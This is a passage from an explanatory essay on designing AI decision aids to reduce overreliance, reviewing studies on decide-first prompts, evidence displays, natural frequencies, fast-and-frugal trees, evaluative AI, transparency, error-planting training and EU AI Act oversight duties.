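Requiring people to decide before they see advice may have no drawback if they would do so anyway. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants judged whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery while a clock counted down. The software's recommendation appeared partway through the countdown, and most participants had already answered by then. They later switched from a wrong answer to a right recommendation 15 times, and to a wrong recommendation only twice.

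### Saving it for doubtful cases

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the software raises 100 alarms and gets 10 of them wrong. It marks 20 alarms as doubtful, and 6 of the 10 mistakes are among them. With a 30-second wait and the same 16-point fall in overreliance, the results would be:

| Where the wait applies | Total waiting | Mistakes prevented | Waiting per mistake |
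|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 alarms | 50 minutes | 1.6 | 31 minutes |
| The 20 doubtful alarms | 10 minutes | 0.96 | 10 minutes |
| The other 80 alarms | 40 minutes | 0.64 | 63 minutes |

The software is wrong in 30% of the doubtful alarms and 5% of the others. If forcing users to think first raises accuracy only when the software is wrong more than about 21% of the time, as the ingredient experiment implies, it would help with the doubtful alarms and do harm with the rest.

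This depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Doctors would give no extra thought to the 4 mistakes it makes with high confidence, and if they learn that the screen pauses only for doubtful alarms, they may check the others even less. More time alone may not be enough either, since it barely helped in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues.

The other way to save time is to slow down only the doctors who accept too much bad advice, as the small analysis by Swaroop and colleagues suggested. But other staff would soon notice which doctors had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice.

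### Getting stuck on one's own answer

It is easy to measure how much time users spend deciding before they see the AI's advice, but harder to tell whether deciding first only replaces one error with another. A doctor who has entered "let him sleep" may defend that answer even when the alarm is right. De Brito Duarte and Campos warn about this kind of anchoring.

Some evidence supports this. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who had already read product reviews often didn't change their opinion at all after seeing an AI's summary of them. The summary had more influence when it came first. This may be because a summary adds little for someone who has read the originals, rather than because people were stubborn. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more right advice but were also better at keeping their own right answers. The study didn't assign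 them to take longer, so the time may reflect how unsure they were. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatology doctors all answered before seeing the advice, and they lost more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

Cau and Spano cite studies that raise nearly the opposite worry. When people decide before seeing the AI's advice and their answers then improve, they may only have moved towards that advice, including when it was wrong, without thinking more critically.

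How much harm stubbornness does depends on who is usually right when the doctor and the software disagree. In the earlier example, the doctor judges 80 patients in 100 correctly and the software judges 90 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 26 patients on a yes-or-no question, and the software will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about 8. If deciding first makes her reject the software's advice in an extra 10% of these disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, she will avoid 0.8 of the software's mistakes and add 1.8 of her own. Deciding first reduces her total mistakes only if it raises her rejection rate for wrong advice by more than 2.25 times as much as her rejection rate for right advice.

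## Explanations that can be checked in time, and preparation beforehand

A forced pause takes time whether or not the doctor uses it well. A hospital could instead make each check quicker, or have staff do part of the thinking before any alarm sounds. In the checking-rule table, a hurried doctor did better to accept an alarm without checking, because a check prevented an expected loss of 2 but the delay caused a loss of 6. Suppose the screen showed the physiotherapy record beside the lactate reading, so that the delay caused a loss of only 1 and a check caught 40% of mistakes instead of 20%. The expected benefit of checking would rise to 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4, which is more than the loss of 1, so she should check.

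### Evidence within reach

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, which suggests putting the evidence itself on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how people use such evidence. They asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. Participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false on each claim, along with its stated certainty. They could open each of the two documents behind the verdict with one click, on the same screen. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. The verdicts were wrong for half the claims.

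Two of the three groups also read a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the model's certainty.

| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people followed the links only about 10 to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues think easy access explains part of the difference.

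The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. People who read explanations opened fewer documents and did not clearly accept more wrong verdicts, so a short summary may save some reading. But people still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Everyone had the documents, so the study can't show how many mistakes they prevented. Participants could also ask for more research without penalty, whereas a doctor who orders another test may delay treatment.

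In pilot sessions, the researchers asked people only to judge whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them pay attention to it. But a hospital that wanted good decisions might have been happy with how people behaved in the pilot.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 medical students and doctors on a task closer to hospital work. The participants judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could also open a card listing where to look on the image and which signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The others had only the advice.

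| When the advice was wrong | Advice only | Advice and evidence card |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between the advice and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The increases in glances and viewing time were statistically significant, and both were larger when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Han and colleagues don't treat the 5-point gain in rejections as evidence of better diagnosis, and with 168 such judgments in each group, the gain could easily be due to chance. More glances can also mean people were confused.

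However, the reported glancing rates imply that the card added only about 1.2 seconds per image. If the 5-point gain were real, the card would add 1.2/(0.25 × 0.053), or about 90 seconds, for each mistake prevented, compared with more than 12 minutes for the 30-second wait in the last section. That alone would make a larger trial worth running.

### Counts instead of percentages

Some of the reading errors in earlier sections come from the format of the numbers. A natural frequency is a count that keeps the whole group in view. For the ward alarm, the screen could read:

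- Of 1,000 patients on this ward, 200 had both signs.
- Of those 200, 60 deteriorated.

In the day-surgery unit, the same software would report that 160 of 1,000 patients had both signs and that 6 of those 160 deteriorated. The doctor would no longer have to factor in the base rate herself. She would also be less likely to confuse the share of deteriorating patients who had both signs (60%) with the chance that a patient with both signs will deteriorate, because the 60% figure doesn't appear.

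In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles on natural frequencies. The format raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, so most people still got the problems wrong. But participants had to calculate the answers themselves, which hospital software can do for the doctor.

Visible sample sizes may help less. In the film experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people saw how many films supported each rule and paid no measurable attention to it. A range for the rule's accuracy might be harder to ignore. A rule that was right in 3 of 3 cases has a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 100%, while one that was right in 180 of 200 has an interval from 85% to 94%. Researchers would need to test whether hurried readers use the range more than the count.

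### A rule short enough to check

A fast-and-frugal tree asks one yes-or-no question at a time, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. The three-question heart attack scheme from the first section is an example. A tree for the ward could use the earlier figures, in which 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorated. The split in the last two rows is invented.

| Question | Answer | Decision | Patients | Deteriorated |
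|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is lactate high? | No | Let him sleep | 600 | 20 (3%) |
| Is his heart rate fast? | No | Measure both again in an hour | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Has he exercised or had a seizure in the past hour? | Yes | Repeat the lactate test | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| | No | Treat | 140 | 57 (41%) |

If missing a case is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the doctor should treat when the risk is above 20%, and only the last group qualifies. Treating all 200 patients with both signs would mean 140 needless treatments and 40 missed cases, a loss of 140 + 4 × 40 = 300. The tree gives 83 needless treatments and at most 43 missed cases, a loss of at most 83 + 4 × 43 = 255.

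The doctor can check every answer against the chart in seconds. She can also see what the tree leaves out. If the patient takes drugs that suppress his immune system, she knows that none of the tree's questions covered them.

Short trees may suit military decisions too. Niklas Keller and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos (2016) applied one to about a thousand reported incidents at checkpoints in Afghanistan, where soldiers had to decide whether an approaching vehicle carried a suicide bomber. They estimated that it would have reduced civilian casualties by about 60%. They calculated this from old reports, and soldiers under fire might not have followed the tree.

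A hospital would have to compare the tree's accuracy with the software's before replacing the software with the tree. The tree misses all 20 deteriorating patients with normal lactate, and a more complex model might catch some of them. Printing the tree as a summary of a complex model doesn't solve this, because the two will sometimes disagree, and then the tree doesn't faithfully explain the model's output.

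### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which changes what the AI does instead of improving how it explains its advice. The software narrows the possibilities to a few likely ones, and the user chooses which to examine. For each one, it shows the evidence for and against, usually without recommending any. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. When the doctor selects one, it lists the signs that fit, such as occasional bleeding, and those that don't, such as a recent change of colour.

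Miller thinks this would reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject. It also resembles how experts work, since they tend to think of a likely answer immediately and then test it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures the evidence. The weight of evidence that a finding lends to a hypothesis is

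weight = log (how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true / how often it occurs when it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. On the ward, 60% of deteriorating patients had both high lactate and a fast heart rate, compared with 15.6% of the others, so the signs are 3.86 times as common among patients who deteriorate. Multiplying the starting odds of 100 to 900 by 3.86 gives odds of 0.43, or a risk of 30%. In the day-surgery unit, the signs have the same weight, but the starting odds are 10 to 990, so the risk is only 4%. A screen that listed the evidence without the starting odds would look the same in both places and could encourage doctors to neglect the base rate.

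In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the prediction. The model was wrong about half the houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all prices |
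|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw the evidence on all prices had significantly better error scores than either other group. But testing with a model that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people follow the model less. The third group agreed with wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often than the first group, and with right predictions 6.6 points less often. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had then chosen the right price, the third group's design would produce more correct choices than the first's only if the model were wrong more than 24% of the time (6.6/(6.6 + 20.6) = 0.24).

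Showing evidence on both sides doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, but the true price was high. In a smaller follow-up study, every participant who saw that house chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence for and against with two buttons had the worst average error score (0.23, where always answering 50% scores 0.25), and those who saw only the AI's recommendation had the best (0.17). With four decisions per person, these differences could be due to chance. Only 63% of the people with the buttons looked at both sides every time.

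### Whether there is time for several options

But weighing several options takes longer than weighing one. Miller himself recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, and expects it to require more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

Reading evidence seems to slow people down, whether it supports one option or three. In the income study, people with the evidence buttons took 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for the fastest group, who saw only a recommendation. In the house study, where everyone had some evidence to read, evidence on every option added almost no time per decision. People in the income study didn't report a higher mental load with the buttons, though they made too few decisions to get tired.

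Reading time would grow with the number of possible diagnoses. Three diagnoses with six findings each make 18 entries, which would take the doctor 36 seconds to read at two seconds per entry. Ten diagnoses would take her whole two minutes. Filtering out unlikely diagnoses therefore matters as much as presenting the evidence well.

A study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites suggests a shorter version. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best quickly chose a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. The doctor could enter what she suspects on the ward screen, which would then show only the strongest evidence against it, such as the physiotherapy.

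*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested two AI displays with 35 doctors and other clinicians trained in emergency trauma care. The participants listened to reports on injured children and had 30 seconds after each report ended to finish deciding. Both displays gathered the important findings during the report, and one then added recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. Compared with no AI, the display with recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by 80%. The display with information alone raised them by 26%, which could be chance (95% interval from a 21% fall to a 98% rise). Neither display slowed people down.

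The advantage of recommendations over information alone was not significant, and part of it may not have come from the recommendations. The two displays were identical until the recommendations appeared, yet among final answers chosen before then, 64% were right with the recommendation display and 55% with the information-only display. Leaving out people who later corrected an early mistake raises the 64% figure, but there were probably too few of them to explain the whole gap.

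### Helping experts with their own reasoning

In 2024, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose where to divert a flight. One form of support was a recommendation at the end, and the other was continuous information about the airports as the situation developed. Continuous support let pilots reason forwards from the situation to a decision and consider things the system didn't know about. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, so the two can be used together.

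Shao Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians why they had stopped using the sepsis alert in their hospital's records system, and concluded that software should help earlier, while doctors are still forming hypotheses and gathering data. Their prototype forecasts how the patient's risk will develop, shows how uncertain the forecast is, and suggests which laboratory test would reduce the uncertainty most. For the man on the ward, it might suggest repeating the lactate test. Six clinicians tried the prototype and responded well, but the researchers did not measure whether it improved their decisions.

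### Seeing what the system is doing

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have studied what they call agent transparency for longer. Agent transparency means displaying what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, over half of them on military tasks.

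| Outcome | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging the system's proposals | Better in three studies |
| Mental workload | Higher in two studies; the same or lower in the others that reported it |
| Response time | Shorter in three studies, longer in one, unchanged in one |

These results are more encouraging than those on AI explanations. But only four of the 17 studies tested people who did the job studied, and in two of those, they were ordinary drivers. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) pooled ten studies and did not find conclusive evidence that transparency improves performance on average.

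The tasks used may explain some of the good results. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission, based on travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The extra information was a set of graphs showing these figures already adjusted for obstacles such as traffic. It made the students faster and lowered their workload, probably because they no longer had to do the arithmetic themselves. An explanation such as "Lactate +15" does not save a doctor that kind of work.

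The graphs significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when the system also recommended one. But people were better at noticing mistakes in the graphs when there was no recommendation. These results fit Miller's worry that recommendations discourage scrutiny, but not his hope that removing them will lead to better decisions.

Tatasciore and Loft found that clear displays don't remove the effects of a deadline either. The shorter time limit in their experiment also made the work feel more demanding.

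### The navy's display

After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers designed a display to fit how experienced officers think, which is mostly by recognising familiar situations and building a story that explains the evidence.

One part of the display plotted an aircraft's height and course over time, so officers could see at a glance whether it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, along with the assumptions each one required. The navy had therefore tried something close to evaluative AI about 25 years before Miller proposed it.

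In the 1990s, Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert navy teams, who worked through simulated encounters with and without it. Teams using the display spent less time clarifying the situation with each other, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant.

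The test can't show which part of the display helped. The graph of height may have helped more than the lists of evidence, because it replaced a comparison that officers had to make in their heads. More defensive action against real threats was also only part of what the navy needed, since officers have to hold fire when the aircraft is an airliner.

### Learning how the system fails

In 2023, Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, distinguished two needs that designers often try to meet with one screen. People need to learn how a system works and where it fails, which takes time and is best done beforehand. While using the system, they need to see what it is doing and whether it can handle the situation.

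Ward staff could learn in daytime sessions that exercise and seizures cause false alarms, and that the software doesn't take either into account. At three in the morning, the screen would then only need to show when the man last had physiotherapy. A doctor who knows about this weakness can use that line in two seconds, but it won't help a doctor who doesn't, and two minutes is too short to teach her.

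People may not learn about these weaknesses from experience alone. If one alarm in 20 is false because of exercise, a doctor who answers 20 alarms has a 36% chance of never seeing such a case (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Trainers can therefore plant errors in rehearsals. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tried this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. They warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half experienced its mistakes during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not completely prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

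Teaching people about bias has had narrower effects. In an experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but missed just as many problems that the automation had failed to report. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

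Rehearsals can also make staff too distrustful. In Nourani's experiment, the students who saw the software's weaknesses first went on to underrate it. A trainer who plants errors in half of the practice cases should therefore tell staff how rare errors are on the ward, and include enough true alarms for staff to practise telling them apart from errors.

Auste Simkute and colleagues (2021) propose a framework for fitting explanations to the strategies people are likely to use when making a decision, given their expertise, the risk and the time available. An experienced doctor with two minutes will probably match the patient to a familiar pattern, so she needs to see what doesn't fit. With an hour, she can compare several diagnoses and use a fuller explanation. A new doctor knows fewer patterns and may need to be told which findings matter. The framework is based on a review of psychology and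 human-factors research and includes a worked example from journalism, but the researchers did not test whether explanations designed this way lead to better decisions.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many in medicine and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must allow the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. It must also allow them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

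Awareness is a modest goal, given how little warnings and courses have achieved alone. A maker could try to satisfy the awareness clause with a paragraph in the manual. The duty to make oversight effective is more demanding, but Article 14 sets no test for it, such as a minimum share of planted errors that trained users must catch. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

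These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, which would probably include the ward alarm as a medical device. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a missile battery.
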